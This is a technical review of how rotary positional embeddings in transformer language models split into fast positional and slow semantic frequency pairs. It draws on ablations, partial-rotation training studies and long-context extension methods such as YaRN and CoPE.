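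To test the rule, the study trained two-layer models on sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers. Each sequence was divided into blocks with hidden values of +1 or −1, and each number was its block's value plus random noise. The block length varied from 32 to 2,048, but the model always had to output the number 16 places back. As the blocks got longer, the second layer used slower pairs. Their average speed was close to $3.02/B$, where $B$ is the block length, compared with the predicted $\pi/B$.

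The fit is good, but the task is an odd test of the theory. The required number is always exactly 16 places back, where the model can attend to it, so a perfect solution needs only that distance, whatever the block length. The models trained for just 200 steps, though, and may have learned to estimate the block's hidden value from many nearby numbers instead. In that case the block length would matter, and the result would describe an approximate solution from early in training.

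*AdaRoPE* independently checks this with a one-head model that must decide whether a marked token lies inside a given window. Wider windows led the model to use slower pairs. In one example, the head has four pairs, the window is 32 tokens wide and centred on 512, and the model mainly uses the second pair. At the usual base of 10,000, that pair turns 0.1 radians per token, almost exactly $\pi/32$. The speed matches the window's width, despite the centre being at 512, because the choice of pair here depends on how precisely the head must locate the token. However, the pair completes a full turn every 63 tokens, which creates false peaks elsewhere. This may be why models that could learn their own speeds were much more accurate.

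### Evidence from language

The same data study measured how Qwen2.5 1.5B spreads its attention signal over the pairs. The spread was nearly even before training, but most of the signal was in slow pairs afterwards, so training creates the preference. The preference does not depend much on the prompt, since the pattern was about the same for general instructions as for mathematics problems.

To vary the range of dependencies in text, the study trained three 12-layer models on synthetic school mathematics problems with 2, 5 or 10 operations. In longer problems, the solution depended on words further back, and the models used slower pairs. This fits the $1/W$ rule, but it would also fit a purely semantic account, since matching a name over a greater distance also requires slower pairs. The measure can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it depends only on the lengths of each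 pair's query and key vectors.

Natural language is harder for the theory to explain. The study estimated how much information tokens carry about each other at different distances, and found that it falls quickly at short range, then stays above zero over long distances. This mix of short-range and long-range dependence should favour a mix of rotation speeds. But if most of the dependence is local, the model should mostly use fast pairs, and Qwen uses them little. The paper suggests that the broader dependencies may dominate, but gives no calculation that would predict this from the measured curve.

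The models of Karypis and colleagues, which learn their rotation speeds, support the rule better. Their dominant positional pair turns 2.7 to 3.1 radians over the training length, so its speed is close to $\pi/W$ if $W$ is the training length.

### Speed relative to distance

These results suggest two conditions to replace the rule that fast pairs are positional. A pair can signal position if it turns noticeably over the difference in distance the head has to detect, and it can match content if it barely turns over the range of distances where the match might occur.

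Pair 25 of Llama 3 8B turns 0.0059 radians per token. This is just slow enough both to keep 1,000 positions within one turn and to match one of 16 symbols anywhere in a list of 32, so its speed alone does not make it positional or semantic. The original hypothesis works as well as it does because the most familiar positional task, attending to the previous token, requires single-token precision, while the most familiar semantic task, recalling a distant fact, has to work over thousands of tokens.

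The exact limits from the small models probably do not apply to large ones. Sixteen symbols are close together on a single circle, but a head with dozens of slowly rotating pairs can separate far more symbols and tolerate more rotation. The impossibility proofs, like those of Barbero and colleagues, cover only a single layer.

It is also unclear whether each head needs its own set of speeds. *AdaRoPE* argues from its small models that it does, and reports better language models when every head learns its own speeds. Karypis and colleagues found no benefit in a 217-million-parameter model, where the loss was 2.8996 with separate speeds and 2.8978 with one shared set. Each head in that model already has 32 speeds available, whereas the one-head models had at most a few.

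## What do models trained with partial rotation show?

Ablating a finished model shows which pairs it relies on, but not whether it could have learned to do without them. To find out, several groups have trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters in which some pairs never rotate. If slow pairs only match content, a model trained without rotating them should perform just as well. It might even perform better, since any rotation disrupts a content match over a long enough distance.

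### Two designs that share a name

In p-RoPE, which Barbero and colleagues proposed, the fastest fraction p of dimension pairs rotate at their usual speeds and the rest do not rotate. Setting p to 1 gives RoPE, and setting it to 0 gives NoPE. Ordinary partial RoPE, an older design, also rotates only a fraction of the dimensions, but it recalculates the speeds so that the rotated pairs cover the full range from fast to slow. The table shows the rotation speeds in both designs, in radians per token, for a head with eight pairs and a base of 10,000.

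| Pair | RoPE | 0.75-RoPE | Partial RoPE, 75% | 0.25-RoPE | Partial RoPE, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.00046 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.00032 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike p-RoPE, ordinary partial RoPE keeps slowly rotating pairs. Over 4,000 tokens, the slowest rotating pair makes two full turns in 0.75-RoPE but less than a third of a turn in 75% partial RoPE. The slow pairs in partial RoPE could provide a gradual positional signal, so the success of a model that uses it is weak evidence about the slow band.

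### Gemma 2B from scratch

Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B on English Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The table gives perplexity on validation text, with the change from ordinary RoPE in brackets. The RoPE base is 10,000 except in the third row.

| Version | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
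|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| 0.75-RoPE (slowest quarter stopped) | 4.4414 (−0.5%) | 6.4422 (−0.01%) |
| RoPE with base 500,000 | 4.4485 (−0.3%) | 6.4593 (+0.3%) |
| Partial RoPE, 75% | 4.4537 (−0.2%) | 6.4562 (+0.2%) |
| Fastest quarter stopped | 4.4592 (−0.1%) | 6.4683 (+0.4%) |
| 0.25-RoPE | 4.5302 (+1.5%) | 6.5111 (+1.1%) |
| NoPE | 4.8594 (+8.9%) | 6.6429 (+3.1%) |

Three of these versions have 96 rotating pairs and 32 stationary ones in each head, so they differ only in which rotation speeds they keep. Of the three, stopping the slowest quarter of pairs gives the lowest perplexity on both datasets, ordinary partial RoPE gives the second lowest, and stopping the fastest quarter gives the highest. This order fits the hypothesis, but the lowest and highest perplexities differ by only 0.4% on each dataset.

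The advantage over ordinary RoPE is just as small, and Barbero and colleagues report no repeated runs. When Karypis and colleagues trained a 217-million-parameter model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was roughly 0.001 to 0.002 nats. With 0.75-RoPE, the loss is lower by 0.005 nats on Wikipedia and 0.0001 on FlanV2. If Gemma 2B's loss varies about as much between seeds, the Wikipedia gain is probably real and the FlanV2 gain is indistinguishable from zero.

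The hypothesis, though, predicts only that stopping the slow pairs does no harm. These pairs would otherwise have turned a good deal, by 0.9 to 8.2 radians over 8,192 tokens. They include the whole intermediate band described earlier, whose pairs turn by one to three radians over the training length. The slowest pair that still rotates makes 1.4 full turns. The model therefore has no pair that changes steadily across the whole context, yet it predicts text no worse without one.

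The shortness of the texts weakens this conclusion. The Wikipedia dataset has 19.88 GiB of text in about 6.7 million articles, which average roughly 3,200 bytes, or perhaps 800 tokens. Over 800 tokens, the stopped pairs would have turned by at most 0.8 radians. Long articles hold a disproportionate share of the tokens, but most predictions in this test probably didn't depend on distances of thousands of tokens. Barbero and colleagues expect p-RoPE to help more in longer contexts, which they lacked the resources to test.

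0.25-RoPE rotates only the fastest pairs, which all complete a turn in fewer than 60 tokens. It closes 83% of the gap between NoPE and RoPE on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2. Most of the rest must come from pairs with wavelengths between about 60 and 6,000 tokens, since adding those gives 0.75-RoPE. The added pairs evidently help, even though they are too slow to pick out the previous token and too fast to match content across the whole context.

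### What the remaining pairs can take over

Stopping rotation in the fastest quarter of pairs does almost no harm, which seems to contradict the evidence that previous-token heads depend on fast pairs. The fastest remaining rotation in that model is 0.1 radians per token. At that speed, a lead of 10 over the neighbouring tokens would require a combined amplitude of about 2,000, far larger than any in Gemma 7B's previous-token head. The model may instead build positional marks over several layers, helped by the pairs that still rotate. The stationary pairs can also match content at any distance, which may partly compensate for the missing rotation.

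This is compatible with the finding that freezing fast pairs damaged previous-token heads in finished models. Retraining tests whether the remaining pairs are sufficient, because training can move a function to other pairs or layers. Similarly, the success of 0.75-RoPE shows that a model can do without slow rotation, but a model that has slow rotation may still use it.

Failure after retraining is more informative than failure after ablation, because training had a chance to find a substitute.

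### The same test at five sizes

Karypis and colleagues included p-RoPE as a baseline for LeRoPE, their method of learning the rotation speeds. They trained models with LeRoPE, p-RoPE (p = 0.75) and ordinary RoPE on web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens. At the three smaller sizes, they tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found the same optimum every time, so the choice of learning rate doesn't favor any design. The table shows perplexity at those sizes.

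| Parameters | RoPE | p-RoPE | LeRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 30.2450 | 30.2695 | 29.9479 |
| 217 million | 18.2377 | 18.2269 | 18.1335 |
| 608 million | 13.8795 | 13.8663 | 13.8093 |

p-RoPE is slightly worse than RoPE at the smallest size and slightly better at the next two, and it stays slightly ahead at 1.3 and 2.5 billion parameters. At 217 million, its gain is 0.0006 nats, which is less than the variation between seeds. The consistent direction at four sizes is somewhat better evidence than any single gap.

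The shorter training length may explain why the gains are smaller than in Gemma 2B on Wikipedia. Over 2,048 tokens, the stopped pairs would have turned by at most 2 radians, so there was less rotation to remove.

At 217 million parameters, p-RoPE achieved 10.4% of LeRoPE's gain over RoPE. Karypis and colleagues also trained a model with rotation speeds fixed from the start at values LeRoPE had learned in another run, and it achieved 63.6% of the gain. The learned speeds also nearly stop the slowest pairs from rotating, so most of their benefit probably comes from changes to the other pairs, including the one that becomes LeRoPE's dominant positional pair.

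In needle tests of the 2.5-billion-parameter models, all three designs scored too high on finding a single fact within the training length for the test to distinguish them. A model without slow rotation therefore learned to retrieve, as the hypothesis predicts. When the text also contained distracting facts, the LeRoPE model did better than the other two.

### How few pairs need to rotate?

In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) varied the rotated fraction much more widely. They trained models based on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 1B on 100 billion tokens each. They used ordinary partial RoPE, so whenever several pairs rotate, some are fast and some are slow. The next table shows LAMBADA results for the Llama 1B design, trained on educational web pages in sequences of 2,048 tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of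 a passage, which requires the wider context. Lower perplexity is better, and the standard errors are 0.8 to 1.0.

| Dimensions rotated | Rotating pairs per head | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.72 |
| 4% | 1 | 27.71 |
| 10% | 3 | 23.25 |
| 25% | 8 | 23.51 |
| 50% | 16 | 23.89 |
| 75% | 24 | 22.97 |
| 100% | 32 | 22.99 |

The models fall into the same two groups by training loss. Three rotating pairs give about the same loss as 32, but one pair does hardly better than none. A single pair always rotates at the fastest speed, one radian per token. It may help so little because there are no slower pairs to cancel its false peaks. With a base of 10,000, three pairs would rotate by 1, 0.05 and 0.002 radians per token, and these speeds are apparently enough.

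Khan and colleagues found similar groups on a second dataset, at lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and in the 8B model. At 8,192 tokens, the model with 10% rotation did slightly worse than those with 25% or more, so longer texts may require more rotating pairs. Multiple-choice benchmarks mostly showed no clear difference between the rotation fractions.

The loss of some NoPE models rose sharply during training and never recovered. This happened to the Pythia model after tens of billions of tokens, regardless of the random seed, and to the Llama 1B model at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens. Rotating a single pair of dimensions prevented it, as did normalising the queries and keys, but the normalised NoPE models still ended with a higher loss than models with more rotation.

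Khan and colleagues emphasise memory savings as the practical benefit of partial rotation. RoPE software usually stores a table of sines and cosines. The table's size is the maximum text length times the number of rotated dimensions times the bytes per number. For 10 million tokens, 256 dimensions and 4 bytes, the table takes about 10 GB, and rotating only a tenth of the dimensions reduces it to about 1 GB. The stored keys and values stay the same size, so the saving matters mainly for extremely long texts.

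The study shows that most of the rotation in an ordinary model is unnecessary. It can't show which rotation speeds are necessary, because changing the fraction of dimensions rotated also changes the spacing of the speeds.

### Models with only fast rotation

Wertheimer and colleagues come closest to removing slow pairs during training. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, and compared four designs, including high-frequency RoPE, HalfRoPE and their own method, RoPE-ID. High-frequency RoPE uses a base of 652, so every pair completes at least about one turn within the training length. HalfRoPE is ordinary partial RoPE with half the dimensions rotating. RoPE-ID also leaves half the dimensions stationary, but gives the other half wavelengths of only 32 to 2,048 tokens.

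The retrieval column below shows the average score at 4,096 tokens on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks, mostly needle tests. The reasoning column shows the average score on three common-sense tests with short questions. Each cell gives the 1B model's score, then the 3B model's.

| Design | Retrieval (RULER) | Simplest needle test | Common-sense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 39.7 / 46.2 | 100 / 100 | 46.3 / 52.0 |
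| High-frequency RoPE | 16.0 / 28.0 | 42.0 / 59.8 | 45.8 / 51.6 |
| HalfRoPE | 43.1 / 51.3 | 100 / 100 | 46.4 / 52.7 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 / 44.9 | 100 / 100 | 46.0 / 52.1 |

The models without slow or stationary pairs lose much of their ability to retrieve but almost none of their common-sense reasoning. RoPE-ID has no slowly rotating pairs either, yet it retrieves about as well as RoPE because half of its dimensions don't rotate at all. These results repeat the comparison between zeroing and freezing, but through training. Retrieval over thousands of tokens needs pairs that keep their content match at any distance, and those pairs don't need to rotate.

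This is better evidence for the semantic half of the hypothesis than the perplexity of p-RoPE, because training did not produce a good substitute among the fast pairs. But the models were small and undertrained, and Wertheimer and colleagues report one run for each design. Longer training might narrow the gap.

HalfRoPE's advantage over RoPE is harder to interpret and could be mostly noise, because the tasks that improve most differ between the 1B and 3B models. In the 1B model, much of the advantage comes from a test of counting common words and two difficult needle tests. In the 3B model, scores on those two needle tests barely change, and the largest gains are on two others.

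Wertheimer and colleagues also varied the share of rotating dimensions in the 1B version of RoPE-ID. The table shows average RULER scores at the training length and at two and four times that length.

| Share rotating | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 2.2 |
| 1/4 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| 3/8 | 39.1 | 32.8 | 27.1 |
| 1/2 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 |
| 5/8 | 36.5 | 31.5 | 17.7 |
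| 3/4 | 33.2 | 27.4 | 21.6 |
| 7/8 | 34.2 | 16.1 | 9.1 |

At the training length, scores generally rise as more dimensions are left unrotated, which makes sense for tasks that depend mainly on matching content. When only an eighth of the dimensions rotate, the score collapses at four times the training length, which fits the suspicion that such models infer position from drift. Wertheimer and colleagues chose to rotate half the dimensions as a safe setting, although rotating a quarter scored higher at all three lengths.

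Another ablation kept half the dimensions rotating but changed the top rotation speed. At the training length, the score rose from 37.4 with a shortest wavelength of 6.3 tokens to 41.6 with one of 64 tokens. At 64 tokens, the fastest pair turns by only 0.1 radians per token, the same top speed as in the Gemma 2B model without its fastest quarter. Two separate experiments suggest, then, that models can learn to do without the fastest pairs, at least within the training length. The 64-token setting also collapsed to 9.5 on the longest texts.

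### Separating content from rotation

In all these designs, as in ordinary RoPE, content sets both a rotating pair's amplitude and, through the starting angle $\varphi$, the distance at which the pair responds most. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove this second influence. In their method, PoPE, every single dimension $c$ becomes a rotating arrow with its own frequency $\omega_c$. Content sets only the arrow's length $\mu$, through the softplus function $\ln(1+e^x)$, which is always positive. The logit for a key $r$ tokens back, before scaling, is

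$$\sum_c \mu_{q,c}\,\mu_{k,c}\cos(\omega_c r - \delta_c),$$

where $\delta_c$ is a learned angle that is the same for all tokens. A fast dimension can now carry content without any change in the distance it prefers.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested partial rotation on a task that needs both a content match and an exact step. In the string KfeSr, the letter two places to the left of S is f. The model is given a string of 20 to 40 letters, one letter from it and a shift of up to 15 places in either direction, and must give the letter at the new position. After training on a million examples, models with RoPE were right 11% of the time on average. Rotating only half the dimensions raised this to 28.5%, and PoPE reached 95%. Stationary pairs make it easier to find S, but the model still has to move an exact number of places from there. They attribute the remaining failures to the content-dependent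 angles in the rotating half. The training set was deliberately small, so the scores measure how easily each design learns the task, not whether it could ever learn it.

PoPE also improves language modelling more than p-RoPE does. It lowers perplexity by 1.0% at 124 million parameters, 1.7% at 253 million and 2.5% at 774 million, and uses about 6% more computation in the largest model at 1,024 tokens. Replacing softplus with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, removed the whole advantage, even though ReLU keeps content out of the angle just as completely. Softplus may therefore help for some other reason, perhaps because it never cuts off the training signal.

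The RoPE models had long arrows in only a few narrow bands. In the 124-million-parameter PoPE model, the fast dimensions had long arrows in every layer except the first, and the 253-million-parameter model also made more use of the highest frequencies. Barbero and colleagues' explanation of the short arrows in Gemma 7B implies that fast rotation is harmful in itself. If so, the fast dimensions should have had short arrows in the PoPE models too. The preference for slow pairs may therefore depend partly on the way RoPE mixes content with distance.

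Two details make this comparison less clear. With softplus, an entry of zero still gives an arrow of length 0.69, so a dimension that the model hardly uses doesn't look empty. A fast dimension whose arrow has the same length for every token would carry no content, only a preference for certain distances.

The learned angles $\delta_c$ moved away from their starting value of zero only in the faster dimensions. This suggests a division between fast positional dimensions and slow semantic ones, but the starting value could also explain it. Near zero, a small change in $\delta_c$ alters the logit in proportion to $\sin(\omega_c r)$, which is tiny for a slow dimension, so $\delta_c$ receives only a small gradient there.

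### Released models

Developers began leaving some dimensions unrotated well before anyone compared the alternatives at scale. Khan and colleagues report that GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia rotate a quarter of the dimensions, and they trace this choice to small experiments for GPT-NeoX with a 124-million-parameter model and 82 million tokens. The Llama models and most Qwen models rotate every dimension in the layers that use RoPE. The table lists more recent open-weight models that don't rotate everything.

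| Model | What rotates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | A quarter of each head's dimensions | Its developers report better performance on texts longer than those in training |
| GLM-4.5 | Half of each head's dimensions | Khan and colleagues give none |
| Llama 4, Command A | All dimensions in some layers, none in others | Efficiency without loss of performance |
| Gemma 4 | The fastest quarter of pairs in the 31B model's global layers | Less memory in long contexts |

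Models in which some layers use no positional encoding (NoPE) divide positional and semantic attention between layers instead of between dimension pairs. The layers with rotation can track word order and pass positional information to the NoPE layers, which can match content at any distance.

Gemma 4 combines both ideas. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes five local layers for every global one in most of the models. In a local layer, each token attends only to a window of recent tokens, while in a global layer it attends to everything before it. Only the global layers use p-RoPE. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* model card presents p-RoPE, together with using the same vectors as keys and values, as a way to save memory in long contexts. Leaving a pair of dimensions unrotated doesn't make a key smaller, so the saving must come from sharing the vectors. The two choices may be connected because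 RoPE rotates keys but not values, so a vector that is mostly unrotated can more easily serve as both.

The global layers in Gemma 4's 31B model use a base of 1,000,000 and rotate a quarter of their pairs. The slowest of these rotating pairs completes a turn in under 200 tokens. Ordinary partial RoPE with the same base and fraction would include pairs that take millions of tokens to complete a turn. Gemma 4's global layers have no pairs between those that turn in under 200 tokens and those that don't rotate, although the context is 256,000 tokens long.

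Rotating only the fastest quarter of frequencies made Gemma 2B's predictions worse, but that restriction applied to every layer. In Gemma 4, the local layers can supply the positional information that the global layers lack. Gemma 4's design suggests that a competitive model doesn't need slow rotation, even over very long texts. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because Gemma 4 also differs from its predecessor in other ways. For example, Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists shared keys and values among the model's changes for long contexts.

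## What do long-context failures and their repairs show about the two bands?

Soon after a text exceeds the training length, a model with ordinary RoPE usually makes much worse predictions and stops finding facts in the text. Since 2023, researchers have repaired this mainly by changing how fast pairs rotate. They designed these methods to lengthen contexts rather than to test the hypothesis, but most of the methods treat fast and slow pairs differently, so the results are also evidence about the two bands.

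### The full-turn boundary

The usual explanation for the breakdown is that slow pairs reach angles they never reached in training. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, which studied Llama 2 in 2023, draws the line at pairs that complete a full turn within the training length $L$. With $d$ dimensions per head and base $b$, the number of such pairs is

$$\left\lceil \frac{d}{2}\,\log_b \frac{L}{2\pi} \right\rceil.$$

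For Llama 2, $d$ is 128, $b$ is 10,000 and $L$ is 4,096. Dividing 4,096 by 2π gives 652, whose logarithm to base 10,000 is 0.7036. Multiplying that by 64 gives 45.03, which rounds up to 46 and leaves the 18 slower pairs counted earlier. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, still uses this boundary but notes that the evidence comes mainly from Llama 2.

The boundary doesn't show how far each pair strays. The table compares four pairs at the training length and at twice that length.

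| Pair | Turn over 4,096 tokens | Turn over 8,192 tokens | New part of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.3 radians | 12.6 radians | none |
| 46 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 0.8 radians |
| 50 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 63 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Doubling the text takes pair 50 through the most new angles, nearly half the circle. Pair 46 soon completes its first turn and then repeats angles from training, while pair 63 moves so slowly that it adds only half a radian. Pair 50 turns by about three radians over the training length, which places it at the upper end of the intermediate band, where models seem to keep a gradual positional signal. Wu, Du and Peng point out, in discussing an earlier repair called Resonance RoPE, that fast pairs also reach new angles because no whole number of tokens makes an exact number of turns, but those angles lie between ones that occurred in training.

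*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* also gives direct evidence that the slow pairs are the ones that fail. In Llama 2 models fine-tuned with larger bases, the 46 faster pairs' contribution to the attention score stayed fairly stable as the text grew, while the 18 slower pairs' contribution varied a great deal. Perplexity rose at about the length where pair 46, at its new speed, completes one turn, which is about 129,000 tokens with a base of 1,000,000.

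This doesn't show what the slow pairs were doing before they failed. Wertheimer and colleagues trace the breakdown to the clusters of queries and keys described earlier. Extra rotation spreads the clusters until they overlap, and sink tokens can then no longer absorb the attention that a head doesn't need. The slow pair in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head would fail in roughly this way. It uses content to distinguish a sink from ordinary tokens, but it would fail because of distance. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues also blame particular learned frequency components, whose pattern of scores changes beyond the training length.

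### Four ways to slow the pairs

Four repairs from 2023 and 2024 now belong to the history of the subject, although recent training recipes still use two of them, raising the base and YaRN. Li and colleagues describe them all in terms of how much each pair slows down. To extend a context by a factor $\alpha$:

- Position interpolation slows every pair by $\alpha$.
- NTK-aware scaling, named after a theory of neural networks called the neural tangent kernel, slows pair $n$ by $\alpha^{2n/(d-2)}$. The fastest pair keeps its speed and the slowest slows by the full factor.
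- YaRN leaves the fast pairs alone, slows the slow ones by $\alpha$ and uses factors between 1 and $\alpha$ for the rest.
- Raising the base also keeps the fastest pair's speed, and slows the others more the slower they already are.

The next table applies them to Llama 2. The first three rows extend the context fourfold, to 16,384 tokens. The last row instead lowers the base, which *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* also tried. Each number is the factor by which a pair slows down, so a value below 1 means it speeds up.

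| Method | Pair 0 | Pair 32 | Pair 50 | Pair 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4 |
| YaRN | 1 | between 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Base raised to 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 37 | 93 |
| Base lowered to 500 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Position interpolation by a factor of four keeps all the pairs within the angles seen in training, but it gives a token $r$ places back the score that a token $r/4$ places back used to get. A previous-token head whose score used to peak at a distance of one would therefore peak at a distance of four until fine-tuning corrected it. The peak would also be flatter. For a pair of amplitude 1 rotating at one radian per token, the score at the peak is 0.46 higher than at the neighbouring tokens. At a quarter of that speed, it is 0.03 higher.

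NTK-aware scaling avoids this by barely slowing the fastest pairs, but it slows the middle-frequency pairs too little. With it, pair 50 would turn 4.1 radians over 16,384 tokens, more than the 3.1 it covered in training. YaRN slows that pair by the full scaling factor, which keeps its rotation within the trained range.

### What their success implies

The move from position interpolation to methods that leave the fast pairs unchanged supports the positional half of the hypothesis. Adjacent words stay adjacent however long the text is, so a model needs to distinguish nearby positions as finely as before.

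The semantic half gains much less support, because slowing the slow pairs should help whether they carry content or position. If they match content, slower rotation preserves the match over a longer distance. Raising the base to 1,000,000 cuts pair 50's rotation over 4,096 tokens from 3.1 radians to 0.08, so it can match content at distances where it previously couldn't. If the slow pairs carry position, slowing them stretches their distance scale to fit the longer text. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* explains position interpolation in this second way. It argues that the best speed is inversely proportional to the range of dependencies, so a text stretched fourfold needs pairs that turn a quarter as fast. The paper finds that dependencies in natural language do stretch roughly like this, and predicts that interpolation will help little where the relevant distance stays fixed. In LeRoPE,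 slowing only the dominant pair was enough for the repair, which shows that position can be what needs fixing.

Lowering the base is more informative because it speeds up the slow pairs. After fine-tuning at the original length of 4,096 tokens, Llama 2 predicted long texts better with either a larger or a smaller base than with 10,000. With larger bases, perplexity stayed low up to a clear limit and then climbed, while with smaller bases it rose gradually. The improvement from lowering the base accelerated near 2,608, 1,304 and 652, where the slowest pair completes about a quarter, a half and a whole turn within the training length. Unseen angles therefore cause some of the trouble, since longer texts introduce no new angles once every pair has completed a full turn in training.

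But these are perplexity results. Men and colleagues found that a model with an unsuitable base can keep its perplexity low on long texts while losing the ability to retrieve information from them. They concluded that unseen angles can't fully explain long-context ability. The models that Wertheimer and colleagues trained with a base of 652 had the same weakness even within the training length, so speeding up the slow pairs removes the unseen angles but weakens retrieval. This fits the semantic half of the hypothesis better than YaRN's success does.

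*Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), another survey, describes a contradiction in RoPE. Only pairs that rotate slowly enough can rank distant tokens by distance, and those pairs fail on longer texts. This is a problem for measuring distance, but a pair that only matches content doesn't need to rank distances, so one could stop its rotation.

### CoPE

Li and colleagues tested something close to this in February 2026. Their method, CoPE, slows the 20 slowest of 64 pairs progressively, down to a complete stop for the last. The frequency $\omega$ of each of these pairs is multiplied by

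$$w(\omega) = \tfrac12\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{\omega_{\text{start}}-\omega}{\omega_{\text{start}}-\omega_{\min}}\right)\right],$$

where $\omega_{\text{start}}$ is the speed of the first of the 20 and $\omega_{\min}$ that of the last. Pair 48 keeps about 29% of its speed and pair 50 about 11%.

They started from Llama 3 8B, raised its RoPE base from 500,000 to 10 million, trained it on another 20 billion tokens in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and then instruction-tuned it. For longer tests they added YaRN with a factor of 4. They compared their method with ordinary RoPE and with "hard clipping", which freezes slow pairs abruptly. The table shows scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks.

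| Task | RoPE, 64k | Hard clipping, 64k | CoPE, 64k | RoPE, 128k | Hard clipping, 128k | CoPE, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Questions about long documents | 7.7 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 18.2 |
| Learning from many examples | 85.5 | 82.2 | 86.4 | 82.1 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
| Synthetic recall | 97.6 | 94.4 | 97.9 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 62.8 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
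| Average | 52.9 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 52.7 |

At 256,000 tokens, CoPE averaged 28.5 and RoPE 14.4 on the only three tasks available at that length. Versions that slowed the last 29 or 34 pairs also beat RoPE, but by less. Scores on short benchmarks hardly changed, as expected, because these pairs barely rotate over a short text.

At 64,000 tokens, summarising and answering questions about documents account for about 95% of CoPE's average gain, while CoPE and RoPE are practically equal on recall. At 128,000 tokens, hard clipping is best on recall and retrieved passages, the two tasks that depend most directly on finding distant content. This would be expected if the slow band were purely semantic. But the evidence is inconsistent, because hard clipping scored lowest in a separate needle test at 256,000 tokens, with 57 against 60.5 for RoPE and 78.5 for CoPE.

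Li and colleagues attribute the gain partly to unseen angles, but the slowed pairs shouldn't have reached any in this experiment. Pair 44, the fastest of the 20, turned by about one radian over Llama 3's original 8,192 tokens. After the change of base, it turns by about the same amount over 64,000 tokens, and the slower pairs turn less than they did originally. YaRN then keeps the angles at 256,000 tokens within the same range.

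The intervention is also surprisingly small for its effect. Over 64,000 tokens, CoPE changes the rotation of each pair by at most about 0.26 radians, or 15 degrees. This could matter if the vectors are very long, but it's hard to see why it would nearly triple the summarising score without changing recall. The results have no error margins, so some of the difference may be variation between training runs.

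The argument against hard clipping is that a sharp cut in the frequency range makes the score oscillate with distance, which creates false long-range preferences. The proof deletes the slow terms from a continuous range of frequencies, and the proposed fix shrinks those terms gradually. The implementation instead changes how fast the pairs rotate and leaves their sizes alone. A model can also adjust the sizes during 20 billion tokens of training. The theorem therefore only loosely explains why one version beat the other.

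### Do fast pairs disturb content matching?

The problems described so far come from slow pairs, but fast pairs could also interfere with retrieval by adding noise to the scores. Wu, Du and Peng studied this in September 2026 and defined two failures.

In a *semantic reversal*, the wrong one of two keys scores higher only because both have moved relative to the query. Let $D(m)$ be the first key's score minus the second's when both are $m$ tokens back, and suppose that $D(0)$ is positive. A reversal occurs at every distance where $D(m)$ is negative, and the probability of reversal is the share of distances in the text where this happens.

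*Positional insensitivity* concerns a single key. It occurs when moving the key by one token changes its score $S$ too little, relative to the overall size of its terms:

$$\frac{|S(m+1)-S(m)|}{\sqrt{\sum_n A_n^2}} < \zeta.$$

Here $A_n$ is the amplitude of pair $n$ and $\zeta$ is a chosen threshold.

An invented example shows how the two oppose each other. A slow pair gives the right key a steady lead of 3. A fast pair, turning one radian per token, adds a difference between the keys that varies between $-A$ and $A$. The last column uses the formula above to give the largest value this difference reaches.

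| Fast amplitude A | Distances with the wrong key ahead | Largest relative change per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.68 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.86 |
| 12 | 42% | 0.93 |

With an amplitude of 3, the head avoids both failures because the fast pair is never strong enough to overturn the slow pair's lead. The conflict becomes unavoidable only as the text grows. Pairs that were slow in a short text turn many times in a long one, so fewer pairs can keep a steady lead. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, beyond some length, a given comparison must either reverse too often or respond too little to a one-token shift. That length depends on how much of each failure one tolerates. The proof assumes that the fluctuations are close enough to a bell curve.

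This limit applies to one comparison in one head, so it restricts a whole model less than it sounds. A model could use one head to match content and another to resolve positions, and the earlier ablations suggest that models do roughly this.

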